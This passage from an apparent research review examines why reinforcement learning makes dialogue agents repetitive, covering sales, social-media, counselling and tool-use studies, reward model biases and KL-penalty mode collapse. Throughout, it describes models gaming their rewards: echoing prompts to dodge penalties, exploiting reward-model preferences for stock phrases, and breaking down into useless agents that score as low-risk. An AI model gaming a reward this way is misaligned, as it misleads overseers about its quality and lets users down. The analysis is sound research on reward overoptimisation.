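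One fault could trigger several penalties, since a repeated phrase counted as both repetition and a pattern. Krishnan and Evans report that the model learned to avoid penalties instead of seeking rewards. It began echoing the prompt, then its standing instructions, and then any familiar text.

How large the penalties were is hard to establish, because the report gives conflicting totals:

| Version of the system | Largest total penalty |
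|---|---|
| Original, in the main account of the problem | -0.85 |
| Original, in the account of the solution and the later summary | -2.8 |
| After the penalties had been reduced | -0.85 |
| Recommended settings in the notes | -0.65 |

The original total was probably -2.8. Krishnan and Evans say they cut the penalties by 60–75%, which would bring 2.8 down to between 0.7 and 1.12, a range that includes 0.85. The individual penalties they list for the original system add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, so the list may show the reduced values by mistake.

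They also recommend that the total penalty not exceed half of a typical positive reward. Rewards go up to 0.8, so the limit is at most 0.4, and both the repaired system and the recommended settings exceed it. The Meituan study exceeded the limit by more, with a single penalty of -2.0 and a top turn-level score of 1.0, yet its full method produced little repetition. However, that penalty would rarely have applied if the rule for applying it worked as printed.

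The size of the total penalty matters in principle. Suppose a bland post always earns 0.35, and a livelier one earns 0.48 but sometimes triggers every penalty. If the penalties total -2.8, the bland post has the higher average when the livelier one triggers them more than about 5% of the time. If they total -0.85, the threshold is about 15%.

But penalty stacking can't explain all the repetition in this project. In the first long training run, apparently before Krishnan and Evans had added penalties for similar posts and repeated phrases, all eight posts in each batch became identical after about 100 steps, containing only the article's title and a link. Krishnan and Evans argue that identical posts produce no update, and that the training process treats this as safe. This explains why the model kept producing the same post, but a zero advantage is not a reward, so the bland post must first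 have scored better than the alternatives. When Krishnan and Evans penalised similarity between posts, the model repeated strings within posts instead, such as "-SpaceX -SpaceX -SpaceX".

The evidence is also thin. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters and wrote single posts, not conversations. Krishnan and Evans tested it on six prompts and describe the improvements as qualitative observations. They changed the instructions and length limit as well as the penalties, and never compared two runs that differed only in the size of the penalties.

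### Coarse safety rewards for agents that use tools

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) offer a better-controlled comparison in *RUBAS*, although their agents also use tools such as web search. They trained three models with several kinds of safety reward. One was a fixed rule under which the agent scored 1 on a harmful request if it refused and used no tools, and 0 otherwise. On a benign request, it scored 1 if it used any tool. Another reward came from a separate safety model, which scored each completed attempt 1 or -1.

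Loye and colleagues' own method, RUBAS, checks each attempt against detailed criteria covering the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, the safety of its final reply and its helpfulness.

The table shows the results for two of the models. Risk is an average over four safety tests, and lower is better. Tool use measures how well the agent calls tools in ordinary tasks, and higher is better.

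| Reward | Qwen3-8B, risk | Qwen3-8B, tool use | GLM-4.7-Flash, risk | GLM-4.7-Flash, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.7 | 83.7 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| Fixed rule | 24.2 | 80.8 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Safety model | 26.0 | 79.2 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

When Loye and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash with either coarse reward, the agent produced repetitive text or failed to call a tool in most of the ordinary tasks. This happened in all three training runs for each reward. Yet these agents had lower risk scores than the working agent trained with RUBAS, partly because an agent that can't use its tools can't do much harm with them. This result fits the idea of pseudo-compliance better than any result in the sales study does.

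Loye and colleagues attribute the failure to coarse rewards, which carry little information about an attempt. The fixed rule, for instance, gives a reasoned refusal the same reward as an empty one. The mix of training requests could have made this worse. About 85% of them were harmful, so an agent that refused everything would have earned an average reward of 0.85 under the fixed rule.

But neither Qwen3-8B nor Qwen3-14B broke down under the same rewards and mix of requests. Loye and colleagues suggest that GLM-4.7-Flash is more sensitive to reward design, and note that it uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time.

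Detailed criteria did not always prevent a breakdown either. In another comparison, Loye and colleagues used the RUBAS criteria to pick the best and worst of 12 replies to each request, then trained GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3-14B to prefer the best one, without having them generate new replies during training. Both models broke down as a result. After the breakdown, GLM-4.7-Flash had a risk score of 6.9, the lowest of any agent in the study.

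## Can a reward model teach formulas without any safety rule?

Stock phrases can also develop when the reward contains no rule about safety. In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues, most of them at the digital health company Sword Health, reported training a counselling agent with a reward model built on psychologists' preferences. The agent's reward kept rising, but partway through training its counselling began to worsen on a separate test. By the end, more than half of its replies opened with "Okay".

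### Rising scores, worse counselling

Baldo and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it for clinical appropriateness. They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning on excerpts from 10,000 real counselling conversations. At each step, the agent wrote 16 possible replies to each of 32 excerpts, and the reward model scored them. The reward model had learned from about 30,000 examples, and it agreed with the recorded preference on 78% of test examples.

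The separate test was the benchmark in *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), also from Sword Health. The agent counsels a simulated patient, and a judge model rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. One criterion, AI-specific communication quality, covers how natural the replies are. Agents get low ratings for repeating phrases, hedging too much, or thanking patients for sharing without following up.

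The table shows the ratings at the best point in training and the final ratings, which are averages over steps 150 to 200. The last column is for Dynalize, a method explained below.

| Criterion | Reward model alone, peak | Reward model alone, end | Dynalize, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
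| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Relationship with the patient | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| AI-specific communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

When training used the reward model alone, the overall rating fell from 3.69 to 3.39, and AI-specific communication quality accounted for about half of the fall. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. Over 90% of replies showed at least one of 20 patterns that a language model had listed as faults. The average reply showed more than four of them, almost three times as many as at the start of training.

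The fall in ratings can reflect longer replies as well as formulas. The judge was told to lower every rating if more than a tenth of the agent's replies ran past four sentences, and training on the reward model alone produced longer replies. When Pombal and colleagues added this rule in their own tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings fell by 1.06 points for AI-specific communication quality and by 0.40 to 0.69 points for each of the other criteria. An agent whose replies had only grown longer might therefore show a similar pattern of lower ratings, but the length rule doesn't affect the count of "Okay" openings.

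### Why a harmless opening becomes a fault

The reward model scores one reply in one conversation at a time, so the score can't reflect how often the agent opens with "Okay" elsewhere. If "Okay" slightly raises the score in most conversations, training reinforces it in all of those, and the reward doesn't fall as the opening becomes more common.

Even a very small push at each training step can make a formula common. If 1% of replies initially opened with "Okay" and each step raised the odds of this opening by 2.5%, nearly 60% would open with it after 200 steps.

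*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Identifying a tic takes repeated observations, across similar conversations or within a long one. A psychologist who judges a single reply therefore can't identify one, and neither can a reward model trained on such judgements.

Baldo and colleagues don't explain why "Okay" scored well. The psychologists may have liked replies that began by acknowledging the patient, or the reward model may have learned a preference that they didn't have. Reward models often learn such preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured vague, jargon-filled, long and sycophantic replies more than human judges did. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found biases in five high-quality reward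 models, including a preference for the styles of particular language models.

Experts' preferences are also an uncertain guide in this field. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study attributes the disagreement more to different clinical outlooks than to carelessness.

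The psychologists may have preferred cautious replies too. If so, the reward model would have learned some caution without any explicit rule. Two other cases are clearer because caution plays no obvious part in them.

In the first, Baldo and colleagues trained the same kind of model to write short stories, using a reward model based on people's preferences between stories. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model's score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 out of 100, then fell to 56.0. Formulas also appeared in the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

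In the second case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score replies with these words above other replies to the same task. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in others. The personality's instructions to be playful explain part of this difference. But during training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions, where the reward didn't apply.

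### Which formulas protect the agent?

Some of the 20 counselling patterns make a reply harder to fault, while others only make it longer.

| Effect | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Protects the agent | Disclaimers before an observation ("tell me if this misses the mark"); questions wrapped in qualifications; reassurance that an exercise won't be a burden; reassurance that the patient needn't do it perfectly; menus of options |
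| Lengthens the reply | Unrequested explanations of why an exercise works; long restatements of what the patient wrote; filler such as "Okay, so"; very detailed instructions |
| Neither, mainly | Telling patients what they have realised before they agree; turning to future plans when the patient is describing the present |

Caution explains only some of the many formulas the agent learned from the reward model. Only about five of the 20 patterns protect the counsellor. For example, a counsellor who offers an observation as a hunch is never quite wrong, and one who offers a menu leaves the choice of direction to the patient. But the first pattern on the list, telling patients what they have realised, is quite bold.

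In one conversation that Baldo and colleagues print, a patient under stress writes that all they can do is pray. The agent trained on the reward model alone opens with "Okay", affirms that prayer is meaningful, and goes back over the patient's worries. It then asks whether the patient wants to talk about something else or keep going. The agent trained with Dynalize says it is glad that the patient has prayer, and asks what they pray for when they think of their grandfather.

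The first reply isn't generic, since it mentions the grandfather's health and an event on Thursday. A measure based on mutual information would therefore show that the reply depends on the conversation. But its structure is formulaic, and its closing question would fit almost any patient.

Pombal and colleagues had psychologists read whole conversations by general-purpose models. One objected to a menu like this one, saying that giving four options to a severely depressed patient could cause "analysis paralysis". Another complained of stock language unrelated to the patient's situation. A menu may seem evasive over a whole conversation even if it looks considerate in a single reply.

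### How Dynalize writes its own penalties

Dynalize adds penalties to the reward while training is under way. It works in four steps:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies and their scores. It looks for faults in the replies that scored above the average for their group, because those are the ones that training reinforces.
2. If it finds the same fault in at least two groups, it writes a penalty with a short title and description. A second check discards any penalty that covers the same ground as an existing one. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
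3. A smaller model acts as the judge and checks every new reply against the whole list.
4. The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled replies trigger it any more.

The reward for a reply is then

$$\text{reward} = s - \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n).$$

Here $s$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of penalties on the list at that point in training, and $\lambda$ is the size of each penalty. Each $f$ is 1 if the judge finds that fault in the reply and 0 otherwise. Baldo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. On the reward model's scale, a reply that scores 0.5 higher than another has a 62% chance of being preferred to it. One penalty therefore removes the benefit of a pattern unless the pattern raises the reply's score by more than 0.5.

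Dynalize can't prevent a formula from developing, because it has to find the formula in several replies first. With Dynalize, the opening "Okay" at first spread just as it did without penalties, and it declined only after a penalty that covered it was added to the list. This was presumably the penalty for conversational filler, which was added at step 47 and gives "Okay, so" as an example.

At the end of training, the average reply from the agent trained with penalties contained fewer than two of the listed faults. Its overall MindEval rating was 3.84, compared with 3.39 for the agent trained on the reward model alone, and its rating for AI-specific communication quality was 3.66, compared with 2.52. The agent trained on the reward model alone still scored higher on the reward model, but only by 1.00 to 0.92. That difference of 0.08 corresponds to a 52% chance of being preferred, so the formulas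 gave that agent very little advantage even by the reward model's standard.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the simulated patients and judged the benchmark. This overlap could have favoured Dynalize, so Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the same conversations. Dynalize led by 0.46 and 0.64 points under those judges, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2.

The large gain in AI-specific communication quality is partly built in, though, because the instructions for finding faults listed longer replies, stacked questions, formulaic openings and templated structure as typical faults, and the benchmark penalizes much the same things. The gains of 0.19 to 0.35 on the other four criteria are better evidence that the counselling itself improved, although the length rule applies to those criteria too. Baldo and colleagues also appear to have trained each version only once.

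The check for duplicates left some overlap. At least five of the 20 penalties concern unrequested explanations, so an agent could lose 2.5 points for a single lecture about breathing exercises. Krishnan and Evans blamed overlapping penalties like these for repetition in their social media posts. The counselling agent's ratings still held up, perhaps because the reward model's score continued to reward good replies.

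### Practising whole conversations

In the runs described so far, the agent wrote single replies to recorded conversations, much like the single-turn sales variant. Having the agent carry on whole conversations during training might have helped, because the reward model's input would then include the agent's own earlier replies. If three of those had opened with "Okay", the reward model might give a lower score to a fourth that did the same.

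To test this, Baldo and colleagues had the agent write up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the agent's reward was the average score. The result was much the same as before. With the reward model alone, the MindEval rating rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, but the rating stayed high with Dynalize. The 13 penalties from this run again covered stacked questions, hedging and menus of options.

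Yang and colleagues concluded from their sales study that their method "requires a multi-turn environment". The two studies used very different rewards, so they don't contradict each other.

| | Sales agent (DuCA) | Counselling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each reply | Length, with a penalty for repetition and copied script | Reward model trained on psychologists' preferences |
| Explicit check against earlier replies | Overlap with the previous three turns | None |
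| Reward for how the conversation ends | Sale, minus violations | None |
| Advantage | Separate for each reply | Shared by all replies in the conversation |
| Result | Inter-turn repetition of 2.71% | MindEval rating rose, then fell |

Averaging the scores of several replies gives the agent no new reason to vary them. If "Okay" adds 0.1 to the score of each reply, using it in all four replies adds 0.1 to their average. As in the noodle-shop example, scoring whole conversations changes this incentive only if the reward falls when the agent repeats itself, or depends on what the replies lead to. Yang and colleagues designed the sales agent's reward to do both.

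The counselling experiment better isolates the effect of multi-turn practice, because Baldo and colleagues kept the same reward model when they moved to whole conversations, whereas Yang and colleagues changed the reward and the practice together. But the counselling study has no measure of repetition between turns. None of the 13 penalties mentions "Okay", so practising whole conversations may have stopped the model from opening replies with that word but left its other habits. Baldo and colleagues don't report how common the opening was in this run.

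The multi-turn version of Dynalize also does little to discourage repetition within a conversation. It penalizes the agent once for each type of fault, however many replies contain it. An agent that has already asked one stacked question gets no further penalty for asking another in each of its next three replies.

### Retraining the reward model

Another possible fix is to correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues used the 20 penalties to build about 15,000 new pairs of replies. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and had a high score from the old reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 examples, then used it to train a new agent. The agent's MindEval rating again rose and then fell as its reward increased.

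Baldo and colleagues say the faults in this run were mostly different from the earlier ones, but at least six of the 15 penalties closely match earlier ones, including those for stacked questions, long restatements, menus and unrequested explanations. Some faults were clearly new, such as replies of only a word or two ("Night."), the opposite of padding. Retraining seems to have replaced some of the old faults without fully removing the others.

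Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain how correcting one fault can produce another. The features that a reward model wrongly favours tend to occur together, so when developers remove one from the reward, training can reinforce the others more strongly. The researchers penalised a small Llama model for every token it wrote. Its replies became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy.

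Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of replies can't distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere, because the trained agent goes on to write replies unlike those in the test. The counselling study fits this account. The old reward model was right on 78.48% of test examples and the new one on 78.61%, and neither figure predicted what would happen in training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model by optimising replies against it while tracking several possible faults, which is close to what Baldo and colleagues did.

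The way the new pairs were built may have contributed to the failure. The old reward model helped choose the preferred replies, so any bias that wasn't among the 20 penalties could have carried over to the new reward model. No psychologist compared the new replies.

Repeated retraining might also work even if one attempt failed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained a reward model over four rounds, each time collecting new preferences on the latest policy's replies. The policy exploited the reward model less from round to round, especially when the researchers kept the data from all earlier rounds, but it still did so slightly after the fourth. They used very small models, and a larger reward model replaced the human judges. In counselling, psychologists would have to compare thousands of new replies in each round.

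## How much comes from reinforcement learning and how much from earlier training?

Chatbots gave stock replies before developers began training them with reinforcement learning. Training a model to imitate human conversation is enough to make it repetitive, as the starting model in the Meituan study shows. One early use of reinforcement learning in dialogue was to reduce this repetition. But reinforcement learning can also narrow an agent's replies, sometimes to a single one, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that the usual training objective makes this likely.

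### Reinforcement learning as a cure

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) worked with a chatbot that had only learned to predict the next line in film subtitles, the same kind used in the 2015 paper that proposed distinct-n. According to them, it often answered "I don't know" because such replies are very common in the training data and fit almost any context.

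When two copies of a chatbot talked to each other, they fell into loops. In one conversation, both kept repeating "See you later". In another, one kept saying it couldn't follow, while the other kept saying its partner was talking nonsense. This version of the chatbot already used the mutual-information score from 2015 to choose replies that suited the message, but that did not prevent the loops.

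The researchers then trained this version with a weighted sum of three rewards:

| Reward | What raises it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering | The other speaker is unlikely to respond with one of eight dull replies | 0.25 |
| Information flow | The reply differs in meaning from the agent's previous turn | 0.25 |
| Coherence | The reply is likely given the last two turns, and the last message is likely given the reply | 0.50 |

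The information-flow reward is $-\log s$, where $s$ is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two turns. An exact repeat has a similarity of 1, which gives a reward of 0, while a similarity of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69.

The agent held conversations of up to five turns with a copy of itself, and training reinforced its replies according to the conversation's total reward. Li and colleagues chose not to start from the plain imitation model because its dull samples would have given the agent little variety to learn from.

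| Measure | Imitation only | Mutual information | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average conversation length (turns) | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |

A conversation ended when a speaker gave a dull reply or repeated more than 80% of the words in its previous turn. The rewards discouraged much the same faults, so part of the gain in length follows from how length was measured. Human judgements are better evidence. On single replies, judges preferred the reinforcement-learning agent in 40% of comparisons and the mutual-information version in 36%. On whole simulated conversations, they preferred the reinforcement-learning agent by 72% to 12%.

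Some loops remained, including a printed conversation in which each speaker cycles through the same three lines: "How old are you?", "Daniel." and "Twelve. What's your name?" The information-flow reward compares only consecutive turns, so it does not penalize a cycle of three. The agent also received only the last two turns as input, so it could not detect the cycle. At other times the agent drifted to a less relevant topic, and the researchers describe a trade-off between staying relevant and avoiding repetition.

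The experiment used small recurrent networks, far weaker than current models, but it shows that reinforcement learning can make replies more varied when it rewards variety.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Most rewards don't ask for variety, and a policy can then become much narrower than the model it started from. Written out in full, the rule given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty is

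$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,\exp\big(r(y')/\beta\big)}.$$

Suppose the starting model has four possible replies to the noodle-shop owner's complaint about the commission. The stock sentence has a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 1.0. The three concrete answers each have a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.8, perhaps because the reward model scores sympathy slightly higher. As before, a gap of 0.2 at $\beta = 0.05$ multiplies the stock sentence's odds by $e^4$, or 54.6. Its weight is $0.4 \times 54.6 = 21.8$, compared with 0.2 for each concrete answer. Dividing by the total of 22.4 gives the stock sentence a probability of 0.97 and each concrete answer less than 0.01.

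The KL penalty is again too small to prevent this, because moving from the starting model to this policy raises the average reward by 0.115 and adds a penalty of only 0.039.

One way to measure the narrowing is the chance that two independent replies to the same message match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. At the start it is

$$0.4^2 + 3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.28,$$

and under the best policy it is about 0.95. Both numbers depend heavily on $\beta$:

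| Strength of the KL penalty ($\beta$) | Probability of the stock sentence | Chance that two replies match |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The starting model matters as much as the reward. If the stock sentence had started at 1% instead of 40%, the same reward gap would raise it to only 36%, and from 0.01% it would reach about 0.5%. If all four replies had the same reward, the stock sentence would stay at 40%. Because the two influences multiply, it makes little sense to assign each stage a percentage of the final habit.

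The formula does not inherently favour bland replies. If one concrete answer scored 1.0 and the other three replies 0.8, that answer would end up with a probability of 0.93. The policy would be almost as narrow, but the owner would learn something about the commission. A concrete answer that starts half as likely as the stock sentence needs to score only $0.05 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.035, higher to become equally likely.

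### Is the collapse built in?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that maximising reward without a KL penalty inevitably collapses the policy onto the highest-scoring replies. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual penalty often does little to prevent this. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one reply $2.6 \times 10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely before reinforcement learning. Better data or more computing power wouldn't help, because the narrow policy is the optimal solution to the objective the developers chose.

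*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Because an exponential is never zero, any reply that was possible at the start remains possible. This rules out only the most extreme kind of collapse. In the example, the concrete answers keep a probability of just under 1% each, so an owner who gets one call will probably never hear them.

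When several replies have equal rewards, the formula keeps them in their starting proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by asking a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured.

The formula doesn't fully explain this result. Unless the starting model gave 1 nearly every time, the best policy should still have produced some 2s. And if most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, a few must have settled on 2, but the formula doesn't allow collapse onto the less likely of two equally rewarded answers. The path that training took must therefore have mattered too in these runs, although the abstract of the revised *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes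 collapse to the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an account of that path. In a simplified model of training, the odds between two replies $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $p$ is a reply's current probability and $a$ its advantage. A common reply gets a bigger push than a rare one with the same advantage, simply because the policy samples it more often.

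Suppose the noodle-shop agent has two equally good answers, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a poor one with a probability of 0.2. The good answers each earn a reward of 1 and the poor one earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying advantage by probability gives the first a push of 0.10 and the second a push of 0.06. The first answer becomes more likely relative to the second, so the ratio between their next pushes is larger.

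Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. An agent trained with GRPO found both early, but by the end nearly all its attempts went to the one with 35 paths. When the researchers divided each reward by how often the agent reached that destination, the agent kept visiting both. Dialogue may have a similar imbalance, since there are many ways to word empty sympathy and few to state an 18% commission.

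Their equation doesn't quite support their claim that collapse is inevitable under this objective, even with equal rewards. If every reply has the same reward, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. In the example above, the pushes shrink as the poor reply disappears, so the first answer's lead grows more and more slowly. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective so that the best policy keeps equally rewarded replies in their starting proportions. Sinha and colleagues respond that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning.

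A third account concerns limits on which policies the model can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a valid reply and 0 for an invalid one. The ideal policy would drop the invalid replies and keep the valid ones in their starting proportions, but a real network may be unable to represent it. With a weak KL penalty, training then favours a policy that the network can represent and whose replies are almost always valid, and this policy may produce only a handful of different replies. The paper calls this a qualitative prediction.

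In practice the effect can be much smaller than the theory suggests. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen chat model on real users' prompts with a reward model. Under GRPO, the chat model's score for variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, the number of distinct kinds of answer it gave barely changed (from 4.01 to 3.96), and its variety of wording increased. Training that stops well short of the optimum doesn't have to make replies as narrow as they would be at the optimum.

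### Raters who prefer familiar wording

The formula takes the rewards as given. If people prefer common phrases, the reward will add to whatever habits the starting model has. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. They connect it with findings in psychology that people like familiar things and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

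To test for the bias, they used a dataset in which people had rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how likely each reply was under a language model that had not yet had any preference training. They then fitted the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

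where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the reply and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero. Raters found the more predictable reply more helpful even when both were equally correct.

Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\,\exp\big(r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta\big).$$

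The starting probability now has an exponent greater than 1, which widens the gap between common and rare replies. Suppose all four replies to the noodle-shop owner are equally good, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05. The exponent is then 2, so the weights are $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for the stock sentence and $0.2^2 = 0.04$ for each of the others. After rescaling, the probability of the stock sentence rises from 0.40 to 0.57. Without the bias, it would have stayed at 0.40.

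The estimated value of 0.57 would give a far larger exponent, but it can't be used directly in this formula, because *Verbalized Sampling* measures likelihood per token in the experiment and the formula uses the likelihood of the whole reply. The replies were matched on correctness, but the more predictable ones may still have been clearer or better organised, so some of the apparent bias could be a preference for good writing.

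Typicality bias makes it even harder to separate the stages. People use these phrases often, which makes the phrases familiar and also means that a model that imitates people starts out using them. The bias might help explain why a reward model built on psychologists' preferences came to favour "Okay", although Baldo and colleagues didn't test for it.

### Which stage removes the variety?

According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), earlier researchers disagreed about which stage of training makes a model's replies less varied. Some blamed supervised fine-tuning, some the reward step, and others direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model.

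Karouzos and colleagues compared the stages using Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
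|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | -7 | 93% |

In both full lines, supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety and reinforcement learning changed little. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the sharp loss of variety in the Think line to its training data, which consisted of reasoning and answers from just two other models. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model, and training on data from more sources restored some of the lost variety.

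This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning isn't always the main cause, but it may understate the effect of reward training. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models that wrote the Think data, was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the narrowing that the table counts under fine-tuning could come from that training. Reinforcement learning also came last in the full lines, when there was little variety left to lose. It could still remove a lot where variety remained. On a set of school maths problems, the Instruct model lost 37% of the original variety at this stage.

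The rewards also differed from those in sales or counselling, because in the final stage of the full lines they mostly depended on whether an answer passed a check. That stage had no KL penalty. RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it changed less. It solved 50–61% of the school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Some lost variety is not worth keeping, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. Less than 10% of the lost variety was among correct answers on one coding test, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

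The models lost variety mainly in meaning, while their wording often became more varied. On story prompts, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judges still preferred its stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. A dialogue agent with the same pattern would pass most checks for repeated words but could still give every shop owner the same answer.

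Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided the chance that two independent replies from a model match by the same chance for the people it was meant to imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too diverse.

They tested four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on too few examples could move a model further from the human level. One model that had started close to it rose to a ratio of 2.22 on a US survey before it recovered.

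For programming problems, the measure was similarity of structure instead of exact matches. Before fine-tuning, two of the models were too uniform and two were too diverse. After it, all four were closer to the human level. In a separate experiment with artificial languages, very small samples left some newly trained models too diverse.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the model's chance of a match and the human one can't exceed $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the model from the human distribution. A model that imitates people closely must therefore be about as varied as they are. If human salespeople answered complaints about commission with the same sentence 40% of the time, a model that imitated them perfectly would too. Too much variety would also be a problem for a sales agent, since it could quote three different rates to three owners.

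### From matching samples to repeated turns

The theory and the stage-by-stage studies concern separate replies to the same prompt. Repetition within a call is a separate problem, because an agent can open every call the same way without repeating itself during the call. An agent could also pick one of a hundred sentences at the start of each call and keep repeating it, so that calls vary but each customer hears the same sentence over and over.

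Each turn has a different context, which includes a new objection and the agent's own earlier replies, so narrowing may not lead directly to repetition. It would if each turn were an independent draw from the same four replies. The chance that all three replies to the noodle-shop owner were identical would then rise from 0.09 under the starting model to 0.92 under the best policy.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, studied a case where the context hardly changes. They trained a small Qwen model on single maths problems, then told it only to try again after each wrong answer. It gave the same wrong answer every time on about 70% of the problems it failed five times in a row.

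They also compared existing models before and after reinforcement learning on single problems. The share of new answers fell in every case, from 78.0% to 65.7% for one large model and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a small one. The small model already repeated most of its answers before reinforcement learning, which made the repetition worse.

Liu and colleagues explain this with the same chance of a match. When a policy concentrates on fewer answers, two draws are more likely to agree, so a policy that doesn't use the conversation so far is bound to repeat itself. A policy that uses past failures can avoid answers it has already tried. However, "Try again" gives a model little information, much less than the noodle-shop owner's remark about the only cook gives an agent.

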